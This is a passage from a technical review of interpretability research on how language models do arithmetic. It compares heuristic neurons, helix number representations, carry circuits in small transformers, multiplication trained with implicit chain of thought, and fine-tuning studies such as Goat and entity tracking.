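A simplified example shows how such rules can single out an answer. Suppose that "226 − 68 =" activates three neurons. One adds 1 point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and the third to every number with 5 as its tens digit. Then 158 gets 3 points and no other number gets more than 2, although each neuron also adds points to other numbers. If the neuron for the last digit is only half as active, 158 still scores highest, with 2.5 points. If that neuron is inactive, all ten numbers from 150 to 159 tie.

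An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic. It accepted a match if at least 60% of the prompts on which a neuron was most active fit the heuristic. This threshold is lenient for broad heuristics. Half of all numbers are even, so for a neuron unaffected by parity, about 50% of those prompts would fit the heuristic "the first operand is even".

The ablations provide better evidence. Switching off all the neurons assigned to one heuristic lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also used the heuristics to predict which neurons would matter for a given prompt. Switching off the predicted neurons lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons assigned to unrelated heuristics.

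### Similar circuits at 97% and 23%

The four models differed greatly in accuracy on these problems.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| GPT-J | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The division scores overstate the ability of the two weaker models, because the task counts only the whole-number part of the result and half of the correct answers are 0. Llama3-8B and Pythia-6.9B are close in size, so size can't explain much of the 67-point gap between their addition scores.

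Despite these gaps, Nikankin and colleagues found the same arrangement in all four models. A few attention heads bring the operands and operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLPs compute the answer. The answer becomes readable at a similar depth in each model, at layer 14 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, 16 of 32 in Llama3-8B, 39 of 80 in Llama3-70B and 17 of 28 in GPT-J.

Baeumel and colleagues hypothesise that a division of labour between attention and MLPs is crucial for arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J have such a division, established by patching rather than early decoding, but still got most of these sums wrong. This is evidence against a strong reading of the hypothesis, because it suggests the division isn't sufficient for adding well, although it may still be necessary. However, the analysis used only prompts that each model answered correctly, so the division could be absent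 on the others.

Removing the neurons that fit a prompt did less damage in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J than in Llama3-70B. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that Llama3-70B has a more sophisticated set of heuristics, perhaps because of its size and modern training. The comparison cannot separate the effects of size and training.

### Errors and training checkpoints

A set of heuristics might fail on a problem because too few of them apply, or because those that apply contribute too little to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation, but those neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower.

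The second result is less informative than it looks. A model gives a wrong answer when another token outscores the correct one, so almost any mechanism would tend to give the correct answer less support on those problems. Measuring how much the same neurons supported the strongest wrong answer would be more useful.

Differences in support can nevertheless produce large gaps in accuracy. If the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival is normally distributed across problems with a standard deviation of 1, a model with an average lead of 1.9 gets 97% of problems right, while one with an average lead of −0.5 gets 31% right. These accuracies are close to the addition scores of Llama3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. In principle, two models could therefore have all the same parts and still differ this much in accuracy.

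Nikankin and colleagues also compared checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, which holds size, architecture and tokenizer fixed. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. On average, the heuristic neurons that a checkpoint shared with the final model provided 79% of the heuristics' contribution at that checkpoint. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, so there was no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

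However, the series of checkpoints starts at step 23,000 because that was the earliest one with good arithmetic performance. It therefore leaves out the period in which the model could not yet do arithmetic, which a comparison of success with failure would need.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the computation more mathematically. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are thus weak in the earlier study but fairly competent in this one. This study used smaller numbers and added an instruction to the prompt, which improved the results considerably.

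Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models place each number *a* on a generalised helix, a combination of a straight line and several circles:

*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10, 100]

Here *h*(*a*) is the residual stream at the number's token, and the matrix *C* converts the nine values in brackets into a full-length vector. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 sit at the same point, so the circle encodes the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers.

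Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 540 degrees, the same direction as 180 degrees, which represents 5, the last digit of 15. Earlier research on small transformers called this procedure the Clock algorithm.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the study ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then measured how much inserting a vector for the original number raised the score of the original answer. At the best layer, the model's own activation raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. A nine-dimensional summary of the activations raised it by 6.13. This summary came from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions with the most variation. A polynomial curve raised the score by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order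 had no causal effect, so the formula can't fit just anything.

The helix doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers. It did worse than the PCA summary on three of five other tasks, including integer division.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how MLPs 14 to 18 combine the two helices, but they suspect that these MLPs use identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

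GPT-J's errors are consistent with a sound procedure whose final stage is imprecise. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Failed carries do not seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because these were not especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. The scores of possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the correct answer also score highly. As in Llama3-8B, the correct answer received support, but sometimes not enough to get the highest score.

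### Two descriptions of the same models

The two papers' conclusions sound opposed, though both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues write that language models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", while Kantamneni and Tegmark see evidence that models "naturally learn to implement complex mathematical algorithms".

Both descriptions could be right. A neuron that responds to operands with a remainder of 2 after division by 5 could be reading one position on the circle with period 5. A neuron that responds to a range of results could be reading the line or the circle with period 100. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as part of a larger mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses together.

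Removing only the circle with period 10 at the operand tokens would be a useful test. If the neurons for last digits then stopped responding while those for ranges still responded, this would show that the heuristics use the helix as input. The test should cover small and large numbers separately, because GPT-J seems to represent numbers below 100 differently from three-digit ones.

This disagreement shows how comparisons between papers can mislead. If one team had studied only a strong model and described a helix, and another had studied only a weak model and described heuristics, a reader could easily have attributed the gap in proficiency to the difference in mechanism.

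### Why separately trained models share a number format

Some of the agreement probably comes from how people write numbers. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, and parity is useful in many tasks, so circles with periods of 10 and 2 help predict ordinary text.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest that circles make addition more tolerant of errors. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.997), but adding numbers along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Tiny deviations are enough to shift the answer to a neighbouring number, and a circle that tracks the last digit can correct this error. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this evidence preliminary.

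In the *Convergent Evolution* experiment, however, whether a model learned such periodic features depended on how its tokenizer split the numbers, so decimal notation alone isn't enough to produce them.

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B were both trained on the Pile and have similar architectures, so finding the same helix in both is weaker evidence for a general tendency than finding it in two unrelated models. Llama3.1-8B is a better test because it comes from another developer and has a different design. Its number tokens also have a helix that passes the causal test.

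### Gated MLPs and the weaker fit in Llama

The helix for *a* + *b* has less causal effect at the last position in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that gated MLPs may have led Llama to use additional methods, but did not test this.

A simple MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a non-linear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A gated MLP makes two readings of the input and multiplies them together, element by element:

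simple: σ(*xW*₁) · *W*₂

gated: (σ(*xW*₁) ∘ *xW*₃) · *W*₂

Gating could help a model learn other procedures, but it could also make rotation easier. The identity for cos(*a* + *b*) requires products such as cos *a* cos *b*, and a gated neuron can compute something close to a product directly. So it isn't obvious that gating should weaken the helix.

There are also several other candidates.

| Factor | GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B | Llama3.1-8B |
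|---|---|---|
| MLP | Simple | Gated |
| Attention and MLP | In parallel | In sequence |
| Training text | The Pile | A newer and much larger corpus |
| Largest number stored as one token | 361 and 557 | 999 |
| Prompt | "Output ONLY a number." | "The following is a correct addition problem." |
| Accuracy | 80.5% and 77.2% | 98.0% |

The study's equations describe every model as having sequential blocks, but GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B have parallel blocks, as does GPT-NeoX-20B. The difference between sequential and parallel blocks could plausibly change where a helix for the sum forms and how cleanly it does.

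Training matched models would separate these explanations. A researcher could train all four combinations of simple or gated MLPs with parallel or sequential blocks, using five random seeds for each and the same text, tokenizer and number of steps in all 20 runs. A gated MLP has three matrices instead of two, so it would have to be a third narrower to keep the number of parameters equal. If the helix for *a* + *b* fitted the gated models worse in both kinds of block, gating would be responsible, whereas if the fit depended on the kind of block, the wiring would be responsible.

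It would take fewer resources to start by giving the three existing models the same prompt. The fit should then be expressed as a share of what each model's own activation achieves, because raw score differences are not comparable between models.

### Equal accuracy with different circuits

Models can also differ internally without differing in proficiency. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six were at least 98% accurate. They then patched individual attention heads using pairs of prompts with the two numbers swapped, and measured how much of the difference between the "Yes" and "No" answers each head restored. They also used PCA to find where in the model the two kinds of prompt became visibly separate.

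| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Next head | First layer whose input separates yes from no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 19 |
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 13 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 18 (partly) |

In the Qwen models, the separation appeared right after the layer with the strongest head, about two thirds of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 had the largest effects, and pushing their outputs in one direction often reversed the answer. In Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, the separation appeared much earlier, about 40% of the way through and before the strongest heads. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the strongest heads in these two models pass on an existing signal and that the computation is spread over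 many components.

The evidence for this is better for Gemma2-9B than for Llama3-8B. Gemma's strongest heads have weak and nearly equal effects, whereas Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. The case for Llama therefore depends mainly on the early separation.

That test has a weakness too, because the plots show only the two directions with the most variation. A Qwen model could already encode the answer in a direction with less variation, where a trained probe might find it. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that their tools work best on sparse, localised mechanisms, and that Llama and Gemma may have circuits that these tools can't isolate.

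Even if the contrast is real, its cause is unclear. Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B are the two largest models, and both are instruction-tuned. Llama's tokenizer also groups several digits into one token, which might let the model compare numbers earlier. But tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma also shows the early separation even though its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, as the Qwen models' tokenizers do.

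### Small models with a known algorithm

Researchers can work out the whole procedure that a small model uses when it is trained only on arithmetic. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained transformers to add numbers written one digit at a time. A model with one layer reached about 99% accuracy on five-digit sums. A model with two layers and three attention heads per layer made at most one error in a million.

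The difference comes from how the models handle carries. They write the answer from left to right, so they have to determine the first digit before writing the later ones. In 55555 + 44445, the units produce a carry, and every other pair of digits adds up to 9 and passes it on. The two-layer model classifies each pair as a definite carry (10 or more), a possible carry (exactly 9) or no carry (8 or less), then combines these classes to determine whether a carry reaches the front. The one-layer model can pass a carry across two digits but not across three or more.

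Such sums are rare. A random pair of digits adds up to 9 one time in ten, so three particular pairs all do so in only one sum in a thousand. A model with a serious gap in its procedure can therefore still get about 99% of sums right.

The comparison comes close to isolating the cause, because Quirke and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the one-layer model. Extra attention heads didn't help, and neither did more training examples with long carries or an additional step before the first digit of the answer. Two layers with only two heads each weren't enough. The strong model contains most of the weak model's procedure and adds a part for long carries, so searching for a missing part works in this case. The strong model uses 36 components and the weak one uses 21, counting each head or MLP separately at each token position.

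Seven separately trained two-layer models for numbers of 5, 6 or 10 digits all used the same steps, despite differences in seed, optimiser and answer format. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) had reported that two one-layer models trained with different seeds and optimisers used essentially the same procedure and failed on the same long carries.

Seven other models, which learned both addition and subtraction, also shared their steps. But Quirke and colleagues had initialized each one with the weights of a trained addition model, so the similarity comes partly from those weights.

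Small models do not always learn the same method. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work by Zhong and colleagues on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. That work found that some one-layer transformers use a different procedure from the Clock algorithm. Mechanisms can therefore differ even when training text, size and tokenizer do not.

### Shared weaknesses in large models

Large pretrained models have trouble with carries too. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that all the pretrained models it investigated look only one digit ahead to estimate a carry. In 147 + 255, a model writing the hundreds digit would compute 4 + 5 = 9, predict no carry, and write 3 instead of 4. With two operands, the rule seldom fails. The tens add up to 9 in 10% of cases and the units produce a carry in 45%, so both happen in only 4.5% of random sums. With more operands, the rule fails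 more often and accuracy falls.

If all the models have this limitation, it can't explain why some of them add better than others on the same problems. But it does suggest where a model that handles long carries well might differ.

*Can LLMs Subtract Numbers?* (2025) found another weakness shared by eight pretrained models from four families. They were much worse at subtraction than at addition, mainly because they often left out the minus sign when the result was negative. The magnitude was frequently correct, and probes could predict from the models' activations whether the result should be negative.

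The models may work out the sign and then fail to write it, or the probe may be computing the sign itself. If the activations encode both operands linearly, as the linear part of the helix suggests, a linear probe can get the sign by subtracting one from the other. Patching the probe's direction would show whether the models use it.

High accuracy also doesn't show which procedure a model follows. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues tested 12 leading models on integers up to 2⁶⁴. They checked whether the models gave the same answer to *A* + *B* and *B* + *A*, whether they could still add when other symbols replaced the digits, and how accuracy changed with the length of the numbers. Yan and colleagues report a "stark disconnect" between high numerical accuracy and performance on these tests. But the new symbols also make the task less familiar, so a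 model that fails with them may still have a general procedure for ordinary digits.

### What unmatched models can establish

Finding the same mechanism in unmatched models is evidence that the mechanism is general. If a helix appears in three models with different MLPs, tokenizers and training text, none of the choices that distinguish them is necessary for it. This evidence covers only the range of models studied, however, and the pretrained models in which researchers have traced arithmetic circuits are open and well behind the current frontier.

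Finding the same components in two models can also rule out explanations of a performance gap. Llama3-8B and Pythia-6.9B both have attention heads that fetch the operands and MLPs that apply heuristics, so the presence of these components can't explain the 67-point gap between the models, although differences in the components' strength or precision could.

The differences support much weaker conclusions. Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in a strong model but not in a weak one. This is stronger evidence that the mechanism explains the gap when equally proficient models rarely differ in the same way. If 5% of equally proficient pairs differ this way, the finding is at most 20 times as likely when the mechanism explains the gap as when it doesn't. If half of them do, it is at most twice as likely.

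The number-comparison study gives a rough estimate of this base rate. If its classification is right, four models had localised circuits and two had distributed ones, so 8 of the 15 pairs (53%) differed even though every model was at least 98% accurate. Six models chosen for convenience can't establish the rate for other tasks, but researchers could measure it by comparing several equally strong models with each other before comparing any of them with a weak one.

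## Comparing versions of one model after different training

Training one model design in two ways removes most of the differences between a strong and a weak model. The two versions have the same size, architecture and tokenizer, so none of these can explain a gap in proficiency. If both also started from the same weights, their individual attention heads usually correspond, which makes it much easier to look for one version's mechanisms in the other.

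Even when two versions of a model differ only in their training, that training could have produced both the internal feature and the greater proficiency, without one causing the other. To isolate the feature's effect, researchers have to change the feature itself, either by training it into the weak version or by copying it from the strong one.

### Two ways to learn multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two small transformers on four-digit multiplication. Each had two layers with four attention heads per layer. They trained both from scratch on the same 80,800 problems with the same learning rate, and wrote all numbers with the units digit first.

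Bai and colleagues trained the weak model only on questions and answers. They trained the strong model with implicit chain of thought, which starts with written working and gradually removes it. For 12 × 34, the working contains the partial products 48 and 360 and their total, 408. After each pass through the data, they deleted the first eight remaining tokens of working, until only the question and answer were left. The model had to replace the missing steps with internal computation. After 13 passes, it answered every test problem correctly.

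The ordinary model got about 1% right, and extending its training to 60 passes did not help. A model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better. But Bai and colleagues also cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that got 95% right, so a much larger model can learn most of the task through ordinary training. They chose the smallest problem and the smallest network for which the two methods gave different results. This makes their pair of models good for studying the failure, but it doesn't show how common the failure is.

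Exact-match scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. The ordinary model got 81% of individual digits right, which is about 1.5 wrong digits per eight-digit answer. It learned the first two digits and the last one quickly and the third one later, but never fully learned the fourth through seventh, so nearly every answer contained at least one error.

### What a middle digit requires

Let *a*₀ be the units digit of the first number, *a*₁ its tens digit and so on, with *b* for the second number and *c* for the product. For each digit *k* of the product, the partial sum is

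*s*ₖ = the sum of *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*.

Adding the carry *r* from the previous digit gives the running sum *ĉ*ₖ, which determines both the digit to write and the next carry:

*ĉ*ₖ = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁

*c*ₖ = *ĉ*ₖ mod 10

*r*ₖ = ⌊*ĉ*ₖ / 10⌋

The first carry, *r*₋₁, is zero, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 4,273 × 5,618 = 24,005,714, the first four digits work out as follows.

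| Digit | Partial sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×8 = 24 | 0 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Tens | 3×1 + 7×8 = 59 | 2 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×6 + 7×1 + 2×8 = 41 | 6 | 47 | 7 | 4 |
| Thousands | 3×5 + 7×6 + 2×1 + 4×8 = 91 | 4 | 95 | 5 | 9 |

The thousands digit depends on all eight digits of the question, through ten separate products. The digits already written don't help much with the carry. For example, a 7 in the hundreds place could come from a running sum of 47 or 87.

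### The running sum and the attention tree

Bai and colleagues tested whether each model keeps track of the running sum. They trained linear probes to predict it from the second layer's residual stream, between the attention module and the MLP. For the middle and later digits, the probes were much more accurate on the successful model.

They also changed one digit of the question at a time and recorded how the scores for each digit of the answer shifted. The successful model responded to all the digits that should matter, while the ordinary model lacked some of the links to the middle digits. This second test adds little to the accuracy figures, because any model that multiplies correctly has to respond to every relevant digit. The probe is more informative, because writing the current digit requires only the last digit of the running sum. Finding the whole sum therefore suggests that the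 model also has what it needs for the carry.

The successful model collects the products through what Bai and colleagues call an attention tree. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores the result at its own position in the text. In the second layer, heads at the current position attend to the positions where the relevant pairs are stored.

In the example above, the hundreds digit depends on the pairs 2 and 8, 7 and 1, and 3 and 6. The model stores the first pair at the position of the 8, the units digit of the second number. At the position of the 6, one head stores 7 and 1 and another stores 3 and 6. The pairs that determine most of the carry (7 and 8, and 3 and 1) are at the position of the answer's first digit. Two second-layer heads attend to these three positions, among others, just before the model writes the hundreds digit.

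A first-layer head does not multiply the two digits. If *A* and *B* are the vectors that it produces for them separately, its output is approximately

α*A* + (1 − α)*B*

where α is the share of attention on the first digit. This weighted sum identifies the pair, and a later MLP can presumably convert it into the product. Bai and colleagues did not trace that step in full. They did find that the successful model's final layer arranges the ten digits in a periodic pattern, much like the circles in large models that add, and saw no obvious pattern in the ordinary model.

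### Training the missing quantity

Up to this point, the evidence is only a difference between a strong and a weak model, and tracking the running sum could be a by-product of success. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the ordinary two-layer model again, still without written working, but with an extra term in the loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (*z*ₖ − *ĉ*ₖ)²

Here *z*ₖ is a linear reading of the output of a second-layer attention head at digit *k*, λ sets the weight of the extra term, and the average covers two heads and all eight digits. The extra term trains the model to make the running sum readable where it is needed. With this change, accuracy rose to 99%.

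This is much better evidence than the probe alone. It shows that two layers are enough for the task and that ordinary training fails to find a solution the network can represent. The result also supports a prediction from Bai and colleagues' analysis of the mechanism, because they used what the failing model lacked to choose what to train.

The test also addresses part of the remaining difference between the original two models. The successful one had seen written intermediate steps, which gave it more text to learn from and a schedule that moved gradually from easier to harder examples. The retrained model succeeded without the extra text or the gradual schedule, so neither is necessary.

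But the extra term also supplies intermediate results in numerical form. The last digit of each running sum is the correct digit of the answer, so the model also gets a second signal about the answer itself. Training the same two heads to predict only that last digit would be a useful control. If accuracy stayed near 1%, the improvement would have to come from the rest of the running sum. Bai and colleagues don't report this control, and they don't report removing the running sum from a successful model to test whether the model needs it.

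The retrained model did not copy the original solution exactly either. Its first layer formed a similar tree, but one head in its second layer attended to all the relevant digits at once. Both models performed almost perfectly, so even a matched pair can have mechanisms that differ for reasons unrelated to proficiency.

### A test with controls

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later trained an internal representation without revealing the answers. They used questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with gaps of up to 95 months. Llama-3.1-8B got 36.3% of the 1,074 questions right. It represents the month and the gap on circles like those it uses for ordinary addition, but the points on them are noisy.

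Todd and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, to add a small set of trainable weights at layer 4. They trained these weights only to move the representations at layer 18 closer to ideal circles, using questions in which the month number and the gap add up to at most 24. Accuracy on all the questions rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% of the best version trained on the correct answers.

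They also tried other targets for the same layer.

| Training target at layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| Ideal circles | 73.3% |
| The model's own average positions, moved outwards | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| The numerical values of the month and the gap | 45.9% |
| Ideal circles in randomly chosen planes | 28.4% |
| Ideal circles with the numbers in random order | 10.2% |

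The last two rows show that an extra training target helps only if it concerns the right quantities and uses directions in which the model already represents them. The target here covers only the month and the gap, which both appear in the question. This avoids the ambiguity in the multiplication test, where the extra target contained the answer.

The circles' advantage over the other sensible targets is less certain. Todd and colleagues report each method's results at its best settings, and the circle result varied by about 4 points between random seeds. When they chose the settings on a separate range of questions, training on circles and training on answers both averaged 62.8%.

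### Fine-tuning Pythia on three-operand questions

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a task it does badly also produces a matched pair. In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on questions such as "Sum 4 and 5 and multiply by 3". They used 29 question templates with 1,000 sets of numbers for each. Two passes through the data took about an hour on a single GPU and raised accuracy on new questions from 0.9% to 39.7%.

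They measured how the model's internal processing changed by patching each MLP and adding up the indirect effects. The MLPs in the upper half of the network at the last position accounted for 13.5% of the total effect of all MLPs before fine-tuning and 24.7% afterwards. The increase came mainly from middle-to-late layers that had previously shown little activity on these questions.

Before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B had an accuracy of 59.9% on questions with two operands, and the same MLPs already accounted for 43.2% of the effect. Fine-tuning therefore probably extended an existing use of these layers to longer questions.

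In the same study, Stolfo and colleagues ran a control that makes the interpretation less clear. They repeated the patching with pairs of questions with different operands but the same answer. If an MLP carries only the answer, swapping its output between such questions should change nothing.

| Model and task | Share of late MLPs, different answers | Share of late MLPs, same answer |
|---|---|---|
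| Pythia 2.8B, two operands | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, before fine-tuning | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

With two operands, the share falls by a factor of seven when the answer stays the same, which is good evidence that these MLPs carry the answer. With three operands, it falls only by half, and fine-tuning hardly changed that ratio. The new activity therefore isn't specific to the final answer. Intermediate results could explain this, because prompts with the same answer can differ in them. For example, (4 + 5) × 3 and (20 + 7) × 1 both equal 27, but their intermediate results are 9 and 27. A control that also keeps the intermediate result fixed, such as replacing (4 + 5) × 3 with (7 + 2) × 3, would test this.

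The figures from before fine-tuning are also less reliable, because the indirect effect is a relative measure and the model was almost always wrong.

### LLaMA and Goat

Stolfo and colleagues also compared LLaMA 7B with Goat, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic. On two-operand questions, the late MLPs accounted for 36.1% of the effect in LLaMA and 33.5% in Goat. This comparison and the earlier one differ in too many ways to show that arithmetic training shifts computation into the late MLPs of a weak model but not of a strong one.

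| | Pythia 2.8B before and after | LLaMA 7B and Goat |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | Three | Two |
| Fine-tuning data | The same question templates as in the test | Other arithmetic problems |
| Possible answers | Up to 300 | Single digits only |
| Accuracy | 0.9% → 39.7% | 97.2% → 85.6% |
| Share of late MLPs | 13.5% → 24.7% | 36.1% → 33.5% |

LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so Stolfo and colleagues limited the answers to a single digit. This made the questions so easy that LLaMA got nearly all of them right, which left no improvement in Goat to explain. Although Goat was fine-tuned on arithmetic, it did worse than LLaMA, mainly because it got only 54.0% of the division questions right, compared with LLaMA's 88.7%.

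The share of effect in late MLPs isn't a good measure of proficiency. GPT-J got 67.8% of two-operand questions right when they used numerals and 81.3% when they used number words, but the late MLPs' share was 40.2% with numerals and 27.8% with words. The word questions were probably easier because they covered only answers up to twenty, but the same model still had a higher share on the version it did worse on.

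### Entity tracking before and after arithmetic training

Goat does clearly better than LLaMA at entity tracking, a task that involves no arithmetic. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied this task, which requires keeping track of what a text has said about different objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ends with "Box F contains the", so the correct next word is "apple".

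"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" compares LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was trained further on conversations, Goat on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat on the same arithmetic data with all weights trainable. Vicuna is a useful control because it shows that further training alone does not improve entity tracking.

Prakash and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible. They measured each model's accuracy after replacing all other heads' outputs with averages and leaving the MLPs in place.

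| Model | Full model | Only LLaMA's circuit (72 heads) | Only Goat's circuit (175 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The heads that they found in LLaMA reproduce at least 88% of the accuracy of every version, whereas random sets of the same size get almost nothing right. The circuit has four groups of heads, which work in sequence:

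1. Five Structure Reader heads collect information at the first mention of the box label.
2. Twenty Position Detector heads at the second mention use it to work out where the correct object appears in the list.
3. Seven Position Transmitter heads pass that position to the end of the prompt.
4. Forty Value Fetcher heads use the position to attend to the object and copy it into the prediction.

Prakash and colleagues checked these roles by patching between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks about the third box in its list, and another, with different boxes and objects, asks about the first. Copying the Position Detector or Transmitter heads' activations from the first prompt into the second tends to make the model name the third object in the second prompt's list. These heads therefore carry a position, not the name of the object or box. Each group had the same role in all four models.

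### Did fine-tuning add heads?

Goat's own circuit has 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues describe it as roughly a superset of LLaMA's and conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit, but their results support another interpretation at least as well.

Part of the difference in size comes from the search procedure. It ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, so the researchers chose to start from 90 heads for LLaMA and 200 for Goat. Pruning then removed 18 heads from the first list and 25 from the second. Starting from 200 heads could have produced a larger circuit in LLaMA too. Across the four groups, 54 of LLaMA's 72 heads reappear in the same group in Goat.

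The last column of the accuracy table also suggests that many of the extra heads were already useful before fine-tuning. LLaMA got 77% right with only Goat's 175 heads active, compared with 66% with all its heads active. Silencing the other heads closed 11 points of the 16-point gap between LLaMA and Goat without any training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the silenced heads work against the correct answer. If so, arithmetic training may have improved entity tracking in large part by reducing this interference. However, the 175 heads were found in a better model, and studying LLaMA alone would not have shown which ones to keep.

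### Copying activations between models

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Goat and LLaMA on the same prompt and copied the outputs of one group of heads from Goat into LLaMA, a method they call cross-model activation patching. Copying the Value Fetcher heads raised LLaMA's accuracy to Goat's level. Copying the Position Transmitter heads also improved it substantially, and the results for FLoat were similar.

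Copying activations from one model into another works only if both models store information in the same way. For example, one model might represent the number 3 as the vector (3, 0), while another represents it as (0, 3) and reads only the second coordinate. Both can use the number equally well, but copying (3, 0) into the second model makes it read 0. Separately trained models can differ like this in thousands of dimensions, even if they have the same architecture and give identical answers.

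A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so it inherits that model's way of storing information. Both models also use the same tokenizer, so the positions in a prompt match. But extensive fine-tuning could change how the model stores information, so researchers need to check that the two models remain compatible. They could copy the same heads' activations from one model to the other on a task that both do well and confirm that accuracy stays high.

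A failed transfer is ambiguous, because the activation may lack the information or may hold it in a form that the other model can't use. A successful transfer is more informative, because it shows that the strong model's activation contains something that improves the answer and that the weak model's later layers can already use it. This rules out a failure in those layers as the main cause of the large accuracy gap between the two models.

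### Where the change sits in the weights

Copying the outputs of attention heads from the strong model into the weak one can raise the weak model's accuracy even if training didn't change those heads, because their outputs also depend on earlier layers. In the extreme case, copying the residual stream after the last layer would always transfer the strong model's full accuracy, but it wouldn't show where training changed the model.

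Value Fetcher heads are close to that extreme because they write the object directly into the prediction. Their outputs would improve even if only the position information they receive had improved. The Position Transmitter result is therefore more informative, because in that test LLaMA's own Value Fetcher heads had to use the position information they received.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, propose copying weights instead of activations. They replace one component's weights in the base model with those of the tuned version, run the same input, and calculate

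effect = (*F*(base with the new weights) − *F*(base)) / (*F*(tuned) − *F*(base))

where *F* measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with the behaviour. The result is the share of the difference between the two models that this component's weights recover. As with faithfulness, the result is unstable when that difference is small.

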